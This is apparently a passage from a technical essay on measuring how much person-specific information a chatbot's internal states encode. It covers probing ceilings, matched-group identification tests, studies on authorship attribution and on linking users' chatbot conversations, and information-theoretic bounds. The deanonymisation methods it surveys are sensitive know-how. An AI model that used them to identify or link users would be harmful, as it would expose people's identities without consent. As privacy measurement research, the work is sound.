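Toubia and colleagues report that the language model reached about 87% of the retest accuracy, but random guessing would reach 72%. The model covers 12.55 of the 22.55 points of accuracy between random guessing and the retest, or 56%. Even that may overstate how well it predicts the individual, because always giving the typical answer of the person's group would probably beat random guessing.

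In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the test with six other models, which scored between 67.8% and 72.0%. The correlations between predicted and actual answers to the same question were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. A model can evidently come fairly close to most people's answers while predicting poorly who will differ from the rest.

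Prediction accuracy can exceed retest accuracy. Suppose the beekeeper would call a joke offensive nine times out of ten. Her answers on two occasions agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a reader who always predicts "offensive" is right 90% of the time.

For numerical answers, the test-retest correlation gives a better limit. If chance fluctuations on the two occasions are unrelated, this correlation is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, and so the highest R² anyone can reach by knowing only those differences. The estimate will be too high if participants remember their first answers. The limit for predictions from the text is usually lower, because one conversation reveals only some of a person's lasting characteristics.

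### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people each talk with a model and later rate how offensive they find a set of jokes. Their average ratings correlate at 0.70 with those from a retest.

| What the predictor uses | R² on new people | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Group attributes | 0.10 | |
| Group attributes and text counts | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Group attributes, text counts and internal state | 0.34 | 0.12 |
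| Group attributes and full text, with a strong reader | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Limit from the retest | 0.70 | 0.28 |

Together, the counts and the state raise R² by 0.24 over the group attributes, but the counts alone provide half of this. When the floor includes the counts, the headroom is 0.42 − 0.22 = 0.20, of which the probe recovers 0.12, or 60%. The strong reader finds the remaining 0.08 in the text, but the probe doesn't get it from the state. The last 0.28 reflects lasting differences between people that the strong reader couldn't find in the conversations, though a better reader might find some of them.

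### When the conversations change

Conditional probing alone would give only the gain of 0.12. The gain by itself can mislead researchers when they compare different sets of conversations, as one of Garg's experiments shows.

Garg trained small transformers to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect and gives more weight to the precise ones. For each of 32 studies, the model received the reported effect and its sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the study's own random error. The true effects also differed between studies, with a hidden variance τ² that the model had to infer from the spread of the reported effects. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total precision:

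T = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the reported effects. Garg then tested the model on much noisier studies than it had seen in training. With linear predictors throughout, the results were:

| | Data like the training data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gain from adding the state | 0.58 | 0.31 |
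| Share of headroom recovered | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The gain and the headroom both fell by almost half, so the states still made the same share of the available information accessible. The headroom fell mainly because the noisier effects revealed less about τ². But the model did worse on the new data, with its error rising from 1.03 times that of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to more than twice as much.

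The same thing could happen with people. Suppose a researcher repeats the joke study with shorter conversations and the gain drops from 0.12 to 0.06. If the headroom also drops, from 0.20 to 0.10, the model still recovers 60% of it, and the gain is smaller because the shorter conversations reveal less. A comparison between older and younger users needs the same check if one group writes less. When two models read the same conversations, the headroom is the same for both, so their gains can be compared directly.

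### Errors in the ceiling

A ceiling that is too low makes U too high. Garg could calculate the exact ceiling for the meta-analysis data, which was 0.82, above the linear estimate of 0.63. Against the exact ceiling, the best probe, with an R² of 0.64, recovered 78% of the headroom instead of the 95% in the table. A floor that is too low also makes U too high, which can happen if the researcher's word counts miss an obvious cue.

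In the joke study, the probe's R² of 0.34 and the floor of 0.22 could support very different claims:

| Assumed ceiling | Headroom | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker reader (0.36) | 0.14 | 86% |
| The strong reader (0.42) | 0.20 | 60% |
| The retest limit (0.70) | 0.48 | 25% |
| Perfect prediction (1.00) | 0.78 | 15% |

The true ceiling is at least as high as the strong reader's score and, if the conversation and the ratings are related only through lasting traits, no higher than the retest limit. Apart from sampling error, the share recovered above this floor is therefore between 25% and 60%, and a better reader would lower the upper figure.

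## Identifying a person among others of the same group

Predicting a person's opinions or answers requires a questionnaire, but identifying a person requires only several texts from each candidate. The researcher uses some of these texts to represent the candidates, then tries to tell from the model's internal states which candidate wrote a new text. If all the candidates have the same group attributes, success above chance can't come from those attributes.

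Most of the evidence comes from voice recognition, face recognition and authorship attribution, the study of who wrote a text. None of the studies below compares a chatbot's internal states across users of the same demographic group.

### The test and its scores

In the simplest version, the researcher represents each text by one vector, such as the average of the model's states over all tokens, and then averages the vectors of a person's known texts to represent that person. The researcher ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the new text's vector. Unlike a probe with one output per person, this method also works for people absent from training.

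Top-1 accuracy is the share of new texts for which the right person ranks first. With 32 candidates, random guessing would score 3%. Recall at k is the share of the right person's entries that are among the k closest. If each person has only one entry, it measures how often that entry is among the k closest. Recall at 20 is informative with thousands of candidates but a poor choice with 32, because guessing would score 63%. A related score, success at k, counts whether at least one correct entry is among the k closest.

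These scores assume that the writer is among the candidates, but the identification rate at a fixed false-acceptance rate does not. To measure it, the researcher adds new texts by outsiders, who have no known texts, and accepts a match only above a similarity threshold. If the false-acceptance rate is fixed at 10%, for example, the threshold is set so that the method accepts 10% of the outsiders. The identification rate is then the share of known people whom the method both accepts and matches correctly.

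Identifying a person gets harder as the number of candidates grows, and how much harder depends on the method. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted a two-parameter curve to 476 sets of results. They forecast that a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only 21% of the time among 10,000. Authorship attribution and face recognition are about equally accurate among 100 people, but beyond 100 to 1,000 people, authorship attribution gets worse quickly while face recognition declines very slowly.

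Matched groups in a study will usually be small, while the real group may contain thousands of people. Researchers can measure accuracy at several group sizes and roughly extrapolate to larger ones. When Rocher and colleagues forecast the accuracy of machine-learning methods for a population ten times larger, their typical error was 10 percentage points.

### Candidates from the same group

This example again uses the 1,024 people in 32 groups of 32. Each test has 32 candidates, including the writer, and the reader picks at random among those who fit what the state reveals. The table shows the reader's top-1 accuracy.

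| What the state reveals | 32 candidates from everyone | 32 candidates from the writer's group |
|---|---|---|
| The group and nothing else | 64% | 3% |
| A habit that exactly one person in every group has | 64% | 100% |
| The group, plus a shortlist of four people in it | 96% | 25% |
| The exact person | 100% | 100% |

When candidates are drawn from everyone, a state that reveals only the person's group scores 64%, because on average fewer than one other candidate belongs to that group. A state that reveals only a personal habit gets the same score. Drawing the candidates from the same group separates the two states completely. Both columns use 32 candidates so that the effect of matching isn't mixed with the effect of having fewer candidates.

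In voice recognition, *VoxCeleb2* (2018) defines two tests in which a system decides whether two recordings of celebrities have the same speaker. One test uses random pairs from 1,251 speakers, and the other uses only pairs of the same nationality and gender. *Kiwano* (2026) reports that a system called 3D-Speaker had an equal error rate of 0.75% on random pairs and 1.44% on matched pairs. This is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Matching nearly doubled the errors, but the system could still tell apart most speakers who shared a nationality and gender.

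The US standards agency NIST already uses matched comparisons to test face recognition. Its *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) adds such restrictions step by step and notes that the people will still differ in unknown ways. Matched chatbot users would also differ in unknown ways.

In a test published by NIST, matching people by race or gender also changed the threshold needed to keep the false-positive rate stable. A within-group test should therefore set its threshold using people who are not candidates but belong to the same group.

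In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) trained classifiers on about 5,000 words from each of 4, 8 or 16 Reddit users who had disclosed their gender, age or native language. With 16 users of mixed gender, accuracy was about 70% and showed no trend as the share of men changed. Taken alone, this result suggests that matching makes no difference.

However, Wyss and Overdorf looked for this trend by fitting a straight line. If people of the same gender are harder to tell apart, accuracy should be low for all-male and all-female sets and higher for mixed ones. A straight line fitted to that rise and fall would be flat. Comparing mixed sets with single-gender sets would test this directly.

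Their other experiment did find an effect of group. They removed the true author from the candidates, which forced the classifier to choose someone else. It chose people of the author's gender more often than people of another gender, and most comparisons for generation and native language showed the same tendency. The classifier's input evidently contains group information, which matters most when no candidate is a clear match.

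### Different topics and a gap in time

Even among matched candidates, a beekeeper is easy to identify if she is the only one who mentions hives. The known and new conversations should therefore cover different topics, with the topics divided between them in the same way for every candidate.

A change of topic or genre makes identification much harder. In *Separating Style from Substance*, Fincke and Boschee (2024) tested authorship models on texts of at least 350 words in five genres, including board game reviews and news stories. They also trained a model on harder examples, pairing texts by the same author that differed as much as possible in topic and grouping authors with similar texts so that the model had to learn to tell those authors apart. The table shows success at 8.

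| Training | Same genre | Different genres |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs and random rivals | 0.570 | 0.225 |
| Random pairs and similar rivals | 0.713 | 0.311 |
| Pairs on different topics and similar rivals | 0.664 | 0.367 |

The model with the best score within a genre was not the best across genres. A researcher who tested only within a genre would have picked a model that relies more on topic. Replacing content words with their parts of speech to hide the topic lowered the baseline's score across genres from 0.225 to 0.199.

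Conversations held close together in time pose a similar problem. If the beekeeper spends a week asking about a house move, that week's conversations will resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with her character. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* addresses this problem in its test data.

This 2026 study leaves a one-year gap between each Reddit user's earlier and later comments, so that current events and short-term interests differ between the two. A long gap also gives people time to change, so researchers may underestimate what the states encode about someone at any one moment.

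### How the comparison method affects the score

Researchers also have to choose how to compare two texts, and this choice can change the score fourfold. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of a 149-million-parameter text encoder trained to recognize who wrote a scholarly paper. The versions shared the same starting model, training data and loss, and differed only in how they compared texts.

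One version averages the token vectors of each text and compares the two averages. Another compares the texts token by token. For each token in text a, it finds the most similar token in text b, and it adds up these similarities:

s(a,b) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

A third version does the same with pairs of neighboring tokens. The table also includes E5, an embedding model not trained on authorship.

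| Comparison | Recall at 20 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged token vectors | 0.121 | 0.294 |
| Token by token | 0.485 | 0.678 |
| Pairs of neighboring tokens | 0.497 | 0.700 |
| E5, averaged token vectors | 0.167 | 0.269 |

One possible explanation is that token-by-token training taught the encoder to keep more information about style. Linear probes found no sign of this. Their peak R² for average word length was 0.575 to 0.580 in all four models, and their accuracy was also similar across models for features such as punctuation and the frequency of "the". But the probes used averaged states in every model, so they would miss any information present only in the individual token vectors.

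Kulumba and colleagues then used state patching to find the layer by which the encoder has the information it needs to recognize an author. They ran the encoder on a text by the wrong author, replaced its states at one layer with those from a text by the right author, and ran the remaining layers. Rank recovery is the share of cases in which the model still ranks the right author above the wrong one, with 0.5 expected by chance. It first exceeded 0.75 at layer 10 with averaging and at layer 16 with token-by-token comparison. The comparison method therefore seems to affect how the encoder learns to organize the information, as well as how much of it remains after the final step.

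The exact layers are less certain than the difference in recall. If the researchers replaced the states of every token, the later layers would receive the same input as they do from the right author's text, and the ranking should recover at any layer. Recovery was low in early layers, which suggests that some of the wrong author's states remained.

A low score with averaged vectors may result more from the averaging than from a lack of person-specific information in the states. Researchers can try several comparison methods on people outside the study and use the best one for the final test. They should leave the language model unchanged, because training it to recognize authors would alter the states they want to measure. The "authors" in this study were teams of co-authors, so its scores don't apply to individual users.

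Averaging over tokens is still better than using a single token, at least for some targets. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) predicted people's emotions, empathy and distress from their essays, testing on people who were not in the training data. For traits averaged over each person's essays, predictions from GPT-2's averaged states had a mean correlation of 0.53 with the real values, compared with 0.32 for the last token. With BERT, averaging was only slightly better than using the model's special summary token (0.43 compared with 0.42).

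Soni and colleagues also tested HaRT, a model that keeps a separate vector for the user and updates it while reading that person's texts. This vector alone reached 0.38, while the model's averaged token states reached 0.60. These results come only from the last two layers of small, older models. They also concern traits that many people share, and the states that best predict empathy may not be best for telling two equally empathetic people apart.

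### Current authorship benchmarks

In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested language models that had not been trained to recognize authors. They averaged each model's final-layer states over a text and used the result to search 21,808 candidate texts in ten languages for others by the same author. Llama 3 8B scored 0.254 on success at 5, the share of searches that place at least one text by the same author in the top five results. The best of the 47 neural models, a dedicated embedding model, scored only slightly higher, at 0.258. Guessing would score about 0.0002.

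Weighted counts of short character sequences reached 0.197, so much of this success doesn't require a language model. Llama 3 8B had a larger advantage over these counts in English, 0.270 to 0.146. Even this gap doesn't measure person-specific information, because the candidates were not matched on demographics and the authors' usual topics could still help identify them.

Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher on longer texts, with 0.135 on texts of up to 10 tokens and 0.543 on those with more than 500. The highest score from any model was 0.838 on research papers but only 0.088 on media reviews.

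Huang and colleagues also report an equal error rate of 7.6% for the best model at deciding whether two texts have the same author. This test includes all the non-matching pairs. Judging from the benchmark's mix of languages, about seven in eight of those pairs combine texts in different languages, so a model can reject them without any information about the individual authors.

### Linking real chatbot conversations

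In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) measured how often conversations by the same chatbot user can be linked. They used developers' conversations with coding agents from SWE-Chat and general conversations with OpenAI's models from WildChat. They turned each conversation into a vector with a separate embedding model and compared the most recent quarter of conversations with earlier ones.

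At a false-acceptance rate of 10%, the methods identified 50–75% of SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of WildChat users, compared with at most 5% and 1%, respectively, for random guessing. The rates fell as the gap in time grew, although the proportions of known and unknown users also changed. Adding known conversations did not always help, because it also added candidates.

The difference between the datasets doesn't show that developers are more distinctive than other people. The SWE-Chat test had only about 30 known users, compared with 500 to 1,500 for WildChat. SWE-Chat users also had more conversations each, and a developer may discuss the same project for weeks.

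Pham and colleagues count a user as identified if any one of their conversations is linked correctly, so users with more conversations are easier to identify. With an independent 5% chance of linking each conversation, a method would identify 10% of users with two conversations and 64% of users with 20. False acceptances are counted the same way, which makes the threshold stricter, but the result still depends on how much people write. Pham and colleagues also report rates per conversation, which are better for comparing people.

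The researchers did not match candidates on demographics, so even language could narrow the set of candidates. They restricted SWE-Chat to English because a rare language would identify a user, but the filters they list for WildChat do not include language. On WildChat, counts of four-character sequences matched or slightly beat the embeddings at low false-acceptance rates, so the embeddings may have added little information beyond the wording.

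A test of residual specificity would keep the basic design but change several parts of it:

| Part of the test | Pham and colleagues | Test of residual specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | From a separate embedding model | From the internal states of the model under study |
| Candidates | All known users | Users with the same language and group attributes |
| Outsiders | All unknown users | Unknown users from the same group |
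| Topics | Whatever users discussed | Different topics in known and new conversations |
| Main score | Users with at least one correct link | Share of conversations linked, averaged over people |

This would require a dataset with demographic attributes and several conversations per person. PRISM is small, so the groups would have to be broad and the topics could not vary much.

Suppose such a test had 20 matched candidates, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. If character counts identified the writer 15% of the time and the internal states 25%, the states would contain information that distinguishes people within their group. But the wording alone would provide half of the 20-percentage-point improvement over guessing.

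## Expressing the residual in bits

Identification accuracy depends on the number of candidates, so residual specificity in bits, I(H;P|G), is easier to compare between studies. Researchers can derive a lower bound on it from a matched-candidate test.

### A lower bound from identification accuracy

The derivation uses Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain as two questions. Suppose a method picks one of M matched candidates as the writer and is wrong a fraction e of the time. Someone who sees the pick, P̂, could first ask whether it is right. On average, the answer provides b(e) bits:

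b(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

If the pick is wrong, they also have to ask which of the other M − 1 candidates wrote the text, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the pick is therefore limited:

Ent(P|P̂,G) ≤ b(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

If the candidates are equally likely, the uncertainty before the pick is log₂ M. By the data-processing inequality, the pick can't carry more information about the writer than the state does, so

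I(H;P|G) ≥ log₂ M − b(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

With 32 matched people and 50% accuracy, the bound is 5 − 1 − 0.5 × log₂ 31, or about 1.5 bits. At chance accuracy it is 0. If groups differ in size, researchers can calculate the bound for each group and average the results, weighted by the number of people. Everyone should contribute the same number of test conversations so that the candidates are equally likely.

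Sampling error in the accuracy makes the bound uncertain too. If the 50% accuracy comes from 200 independent test conversations, its 95% interval is about 43–57%, and the bound ranges from 1.2 to 1.9 bits.

The true value can be much higher, because accuracy doesn't measure how far the state narrows the candidates when the pick is wrong. A state that always narrows the 32 candidates to two equally likely ones also gives 50% accuracy, but it carries 4 bits. Fano's inequality gives the value for the worst case, in which the other 31 candidates are equally likely whenever the pick is wrong.

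Longer shortlists recover some of this. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for approximate answers. If the right person is missing from the top k candidates a fraction e of the time, it becomes

I(H;P|G) ≥ log₂(M/k) − b(e) − e log₂((M − k)/k)

If a state always narrows the 32 candidates to four, top-1 accuracy is 25% and the ordinary bound is 0.5 bits. With k = 4, the bound is the full 3 bits. Researchers should choose k before they see the test results, since picking the best of several values would inflate the bound.

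*Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* by Zheng and Benjamini (2016) proposes an estimate instead of a bound. They developed it for brain scans, where a classifier guesses which picture someone is looking at. Their model treats the wrong candidates' scores as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, and the right candidate's score as a draw from the same distribution shifted up by c. A higher c makes the right candidate more likely to come first, so researchers can work out c from the accuracy. The estimated information is c²/2 nats.

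The table applies both methods to three hypothetical states, with 32 candidates each time.

| What the state does | Top-1 accuracy | True bits | Fano's bound (top 1) | Zheng and Benjamini's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves four equally likely candidates | 25% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Always leaves two equally likely candidates | 50% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gives one candidate a 50% chance and the rest equal chances | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

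The estimate is closer to the true value in the first two rows but is twice the true value in the last. It relies on the assumptions that the state and the people vary in many roughly independent ways, that the candidates are chosen at random, and that the classifier is nearly optimal. In one of Zheng and Benjamini's simulations with only three dimensions, a simpler estimator did better. They suggest repeating the calculation with fewer candidates. If the estimate drifts as the number changes, the assumptions probably don't hold.

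### From a small group to a large one

Fano's bound can't exceed log₂ M for M people, which is 5 bits for 32 people. Picking one person out of the 6,500 Black women aged 25–29 in the Pittsburgh area would take 12.7 bits. Few studies could recruit that many people, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller groups, and Rocher and colleagues designed their scaling law for identification to do this.

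The law starts from an idealized case in which everyone has a fixed fingerprint and nobody can distinguish people whose fingerprints match. Accuracy is then the number of different fingerprints divided by the number of people. If 32 people have eight fingerprints between them, a guess is right 25% of the time. As the population grows, a newcomer is more likely to share a fingerprint with someone already in it, so accuracy falls.

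How quickly accuracy falls depends on the entropy of the fingerprints, in bits, and on tail complexity, which measures how much of the population has rare fingerprints. Entropy alone predicts accuracy poorly. With 40 bits, the model's predicted accuracy among the world's 7.53 billion people is 99% if rare fingerprints make up little of the distribution and 45% if they make up a lot. The popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth assumes that all fingerprints are equally common.

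To apply the law to internal states, a researcher would measure accuracy with, say, 4, 8, 16 and 32 people from one group, fit the two parameters and use them to forecast accuracy for all 6,500 people in the group. The largest sample, 32 people, is about 0.5% of the group. When Rocher and colleagues forecast the accuracy of machine-learning methods from samples of this relative size, the typical error was about 15 percentage points. Their tests covered faces, movements, social contacts and written texts, and nobody has tried the law on a chatbot's states. The law also has no theoretical guarantee when the evidence about a person changes from one occasion to the next, as it does in conversations.

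Converting such a forecast into bits has another pitfall. The table applies Fano's inequality to the example in which accuracy is forecast to fall from 99% to 21%.

| People | Accuracy | Fano's bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 21% | 2.0 |

The bound drops sharply at 10,000 possible writers, but adding writers doesn't, on average, reduce the information a text carries about who wrote it. The bound is looser because the method is now usually wrong and the inequality counts a near miss like any other error. The strongest guaranteed figure therefore comes from a group size at which accuracy is still fairly high.

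### Contrastive estimates

A method that counts only right and wrong picks ignores how confident it was in each one. Contrastive estimates use this confidence. The best-known version, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). To adapt it, a researcher takes the state from one conversation and K candidates from the same group, including the writer. A trained function scores how well each candidate fits the state. Dividing the writer's score by the sum of all K scores gives a probability q, and the estimate is

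log₂ K − average of log₂(1/q)

Suppose the 32 candidates are the entire group and the state always narrows them to four. A good scoring function gives the writer a probability of 1/4, so the average loss is 2 bits and the estimate is 5 − 2 = 3 bits, which is correct.

The loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove a stricter limit for candidates drawn at random from a larger population. If the true information is I bits,

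estimate ≤ log₂ K − log₂(1 + (K − 1)/2^I)

If a model's states carry 2 bits about the writer, the estimate can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64, even though the cap, log₂ K, is at least 2 bits in both cases. Differences between models also shrink near the cap. If one model's states carried 6 bits about the writer and another's carried 12, a test with 32 candidates would give estimates of at most 4.4 and 5.0 bits.

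Ryu and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. It still works as a lower bound, so a held-out result of 1.9 bits is evidence that the states carry at least about that much information. A result close to log₂ K mainly shows that the test needs more candidates.

Ryu and colleagues also propose a correction. Ideally, the score would be the factor by which the state makes a candidate more likely. InfoNCE learns this factor only up to an unknown multiplier, which can differ from state to state, because multiplying all K scores by the same number leaves q unchanged. The correction determines the multiplier by adding trials in which none of the candidates match, along with a "none of these" option that has a fixed score. The estimate is then the average logarithm of the score over true matches, which can exceed log₂ K. It was more accurate in their experiments,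 but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### What a few hundred people can establish

Other methods can't escape such limits entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that computes a lower bound from N independent samples and is right with 99% confidence whatever the data look like. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a procedure will almost always return less than

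2 ln N + 5 nats

For 300 people, this is 16.4 nats, or about 24 bits. The reason is related to the birthday paradox. If 300 samples all have different values, the number of possible values could be unlimited or only a small multiple of 300². The samples would look the same in either case, so a cautious procedure has to allow for the smaller number.

This limit matters for open-ended targets, such as everything a person will write next month. Without assumptions about the data, no study of 300 people could establish that a model's states carry 100 bits of information about such a target. The limit hardly matters when the target is identity, because identifying one of 300 people takes only 8.2 bits.

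In practice, the size of the state, such as the 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS 20B, causes problems much earlier. Zheng and Benjamini point out that methods that make no assumptions about the distribution need exponentially more data as the number of dimensions grows. Even sorting each number into "high" or "low" would create 2²⁸⁸⁰ possible patterns. Almost every conversation would have its own pattern, so an estimate from a frequency table would reach the maximum information even if the states were random. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, warn that estimates from raw frequencies are almost inevitably seriously biased, and that researchers usually need shuffled or control data to tell an effect from this bias.

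Even unlimited data wouldn't make such a table meaningful, because different texts almost always produce different states. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) explains that this makes the mutual information between input and state infinite for continuous inputs and equal to the input's entropy for discrete ones. Well-known earlier studies sorted states into bins and reported changing amounts of information, but at best they measured how tightly the states cluster. Ehrlich and colleagues avoid this problem by training networks that compute with only a few distinct values. Binning an existing chatbot's states doesn't solve it, because the chatbot still computes with the precise values.

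In a study of a few hundred people, the realistic option is to measure usable information. A researcher can compress the states using a method fitted on data from people outside the study, train a simple scoring function, and calculate the bits on new conversations.

McAllester and Stratos also suggest measuring information as the difference between two prediction losses, without and with an additional variable. Conditional probing has the same form. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, because both losses are too high by unknown amounts. A poor baseline predictor makes the difference too large, and a poor predictor that uses the state makes it too small.

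The method can be accurate where contrastive estimates fail. In a simulation with 106.3 nats of true information and batches of 128 samples, it gave 104.2 nats, while InfoNCE, a contrastive method, stopped at its cap of ln 128, or 4.85 nats. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the correct answer, so these are best-case results. They also applied the method to text, using language models as predictors. The estimated shared information was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs.

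### Scores for individual people

All of these figures are averages, which can hide a few highly distinctive people. In a study of 1,000 people, an average of 0.25 bits per person could come entirely from 50 people who are fully identifiable among 32 candidates, at 5 bits each. The beekeeper's privacy depends greatly on whether she is one of them. Rocher and colleagues likewise note that an average identification accuracy of 5% still means that some people are identifiable. They suggest that attempts to find an author among all of a country's internet users might currently work only for a few outliers with unusual styles or topics.

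Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a score for single cases. Their pointwise V-information compares the probability that a model gives the correct label with and without the input. In a study of people, the baseline B would replace the missing input:

score = log₂ f(t|B,H) − log₂ f(t|B)

Here t is the person's actual answer, and each f is a probe trained on other people. The average score is the gain from conditional probing. In this invented example, the two women have the same group attributes:

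| Person | Actual answer | Probability from B | Probability from B and H | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper | Offended | 0.40 | 0.80 | +1.00 |
| Chess coach | Not offended | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| Retired man | Not offended | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

An individual score can be negative even though mutual information can't. Wibral and colleagues call an observation "misinformative" when it lowers the probability of what turns out to be true, as the chess coach's state does. The probe still predicts the retired man's answer correctly, but his score is negative because the probe has become less confident in that answer.

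A low score can also come from an error in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in two language datasets had the wrong label. In a study of people, someone may have clicked the wrong button or entered the wrong age.

One answer is not enough to call a person distinctive, because its score can vary with the model used. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different models' scores for the same examples correlated above 0.80 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only at 0.40 to 0.65 on a grammar task. Researchers should therefore average over many answers per person and repeat the analysis with other probes. The highest scores will also be partly luck. Researchers can pick the most distinctive people using half of each person's conversations, then score them again on the other half to see how much of their lead is real.

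Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a subgroup's average score is not the subgroup's own V-information, because the probe was trained on everyone. If a study includes few older people, their average may be low because the probe had too few examples of them, even if the language model's states encode as much person-specific information about them as about anyone else.

### Surprise at a person's next words

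Pointwise scores need a probe and a set of answers. Language models already assign a probability to every next token, so researchers can also test how well a model predicts what a person writes. If the model gave a token probability q, the token's surprisal is log₂(1/q), the same loss as for a probe.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post about how well GPT-3.5 could guess people's traits from their dating profiles, suggests applying this to users. It suggests that a model understands a user to the extent that it can predict what they say, much as married couples can finish each other's sentences. The post proposes the inverse of average surprisal as a measure but leaves testing it to future work.

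Average surprisal alone would make anyone who writes in stock phrases look well understood. A comparison on the same words avoids this. The researcher gives the model either a description of the person's demographics or the person's earlier conversations, and calculates the surprisal of their next message, w, in each case:

drop = log₂ q(w|history) − log₂ q(w|demographics)

A positive drop means that the history made the message easier to predict. This comparison has two flaws. The history may not reveal all the demographics, which puts it at a disadvantage. It also shows the model what a chat looks like, which would help with anyone's next message. To correct for both, the researcher can include the demographics every time and add a comparison with the history of another person from the same group. For a message of 200 tokens, the results might be:

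| What the model reads before the message | Surprisal of the message (bits) |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 700 |
| Demographics and the history of someone else in the group | 640 |
| Demographics and the person's own history | 610 |

The person's own history lowers the surprisal of the new message by 90 bits, but 60 of these come from seeing any chat by a member of the group. The other 30 bits are specific to the person if the histories are equally long and cover different topics from the new message. Another member's history could be unusually helpful or unhelpful, so it is better to average over several members.

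These 30 bits cannot be compared with the bits needed to identify someone. Suppose an observer had complete files on all 6,500 women in the Pittsburgh group, and one woman's conversations had nothing in common except her. Reading her history could then save the observer at most 12.7 bits on average, because 12.7 bits would be enough to find her file. The model has no such files, so it has to learn from her history what the observer could look up, and this can save it many more bits.

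The earlier conversations can influence the model's predictions only through its internal states, so a person-specific drop shows that the states carry information about the person and that the model uses it to predict text. It doesn't show at which layer or token. A small drop is harder to interpret. The post suggests that chat training may give the current user a special role in the model, so a chat model's predictions of a user's words may not reflect everything its states encode. Measuring the drop after one, five and twenty earlier messages would show how quickly surprisal falls for individuals as the model reads more, a question the post also raises.

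### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Even a correct value of I(H;T|G), where T is a person's answer, can be misleading about what the state contains. Suppose the only thing a state reveals is whether the user writes bluntly or politely, and that whether people find a joke offensive follows this pattern:

| Age group | Style | Offended |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | Blunt | Yes |
| Younger | Polite | No |
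| Older | Blunt | No |
| Older | Polite | Yes |

If the four combinations are equally common, half of the blunt writers and half of the polite ones are offended. The state alone therefore provides 0 bits about the answer, as does age alone, but the two together determine it. This pattern is called an exclusive-or, and here I(H;T|G) is 1 bit.

Conditional mutual information counts the whole bit as person-specific. This fits the definition of residual specificity, because the state distinguishes people of the same age. But the state alone does not encode who will be offended, since predicting that also requires knowing the person's age.

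Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates such cases. It divides the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, and each source can also have unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. The parts add up as follows:

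I(H;T) = redundant + unique to H

I(G;T) = redundant + unique to G

I(H,G;T) = redundant + unique to H + unique to G + synergistic

Subtracting the second line from the third gives

I(H;T|G) = unique to H + synergistic

I(H;T|G) correctly excludes redundant information, which is group information that the state merely repeats. In the joke example, the 1 bit is entirely synergistic. If the state also encodes the user's age, as real states often do, the state alone determines the answer and the same bit becomes unique to H. I(H;T|G) is still 1 bit, so it can't show whether the state is informative by itself, but reporting I(H;T) alongside it does.

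The three equations can't determine all four parts. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that subtracting both separate amounts from the joint amount gives only synergy minus redundancy. A difference of 0 could mean that there is no synergy or redundancy, or that there are large, equal amounts of both. To separate the two, researchers have to adopt a definition of redundancy.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. Some of the properties researchers want from a definition contradict each other, so no definition can have them all. Some definitions allow negative parts, which their supporters interpret as misinformation.

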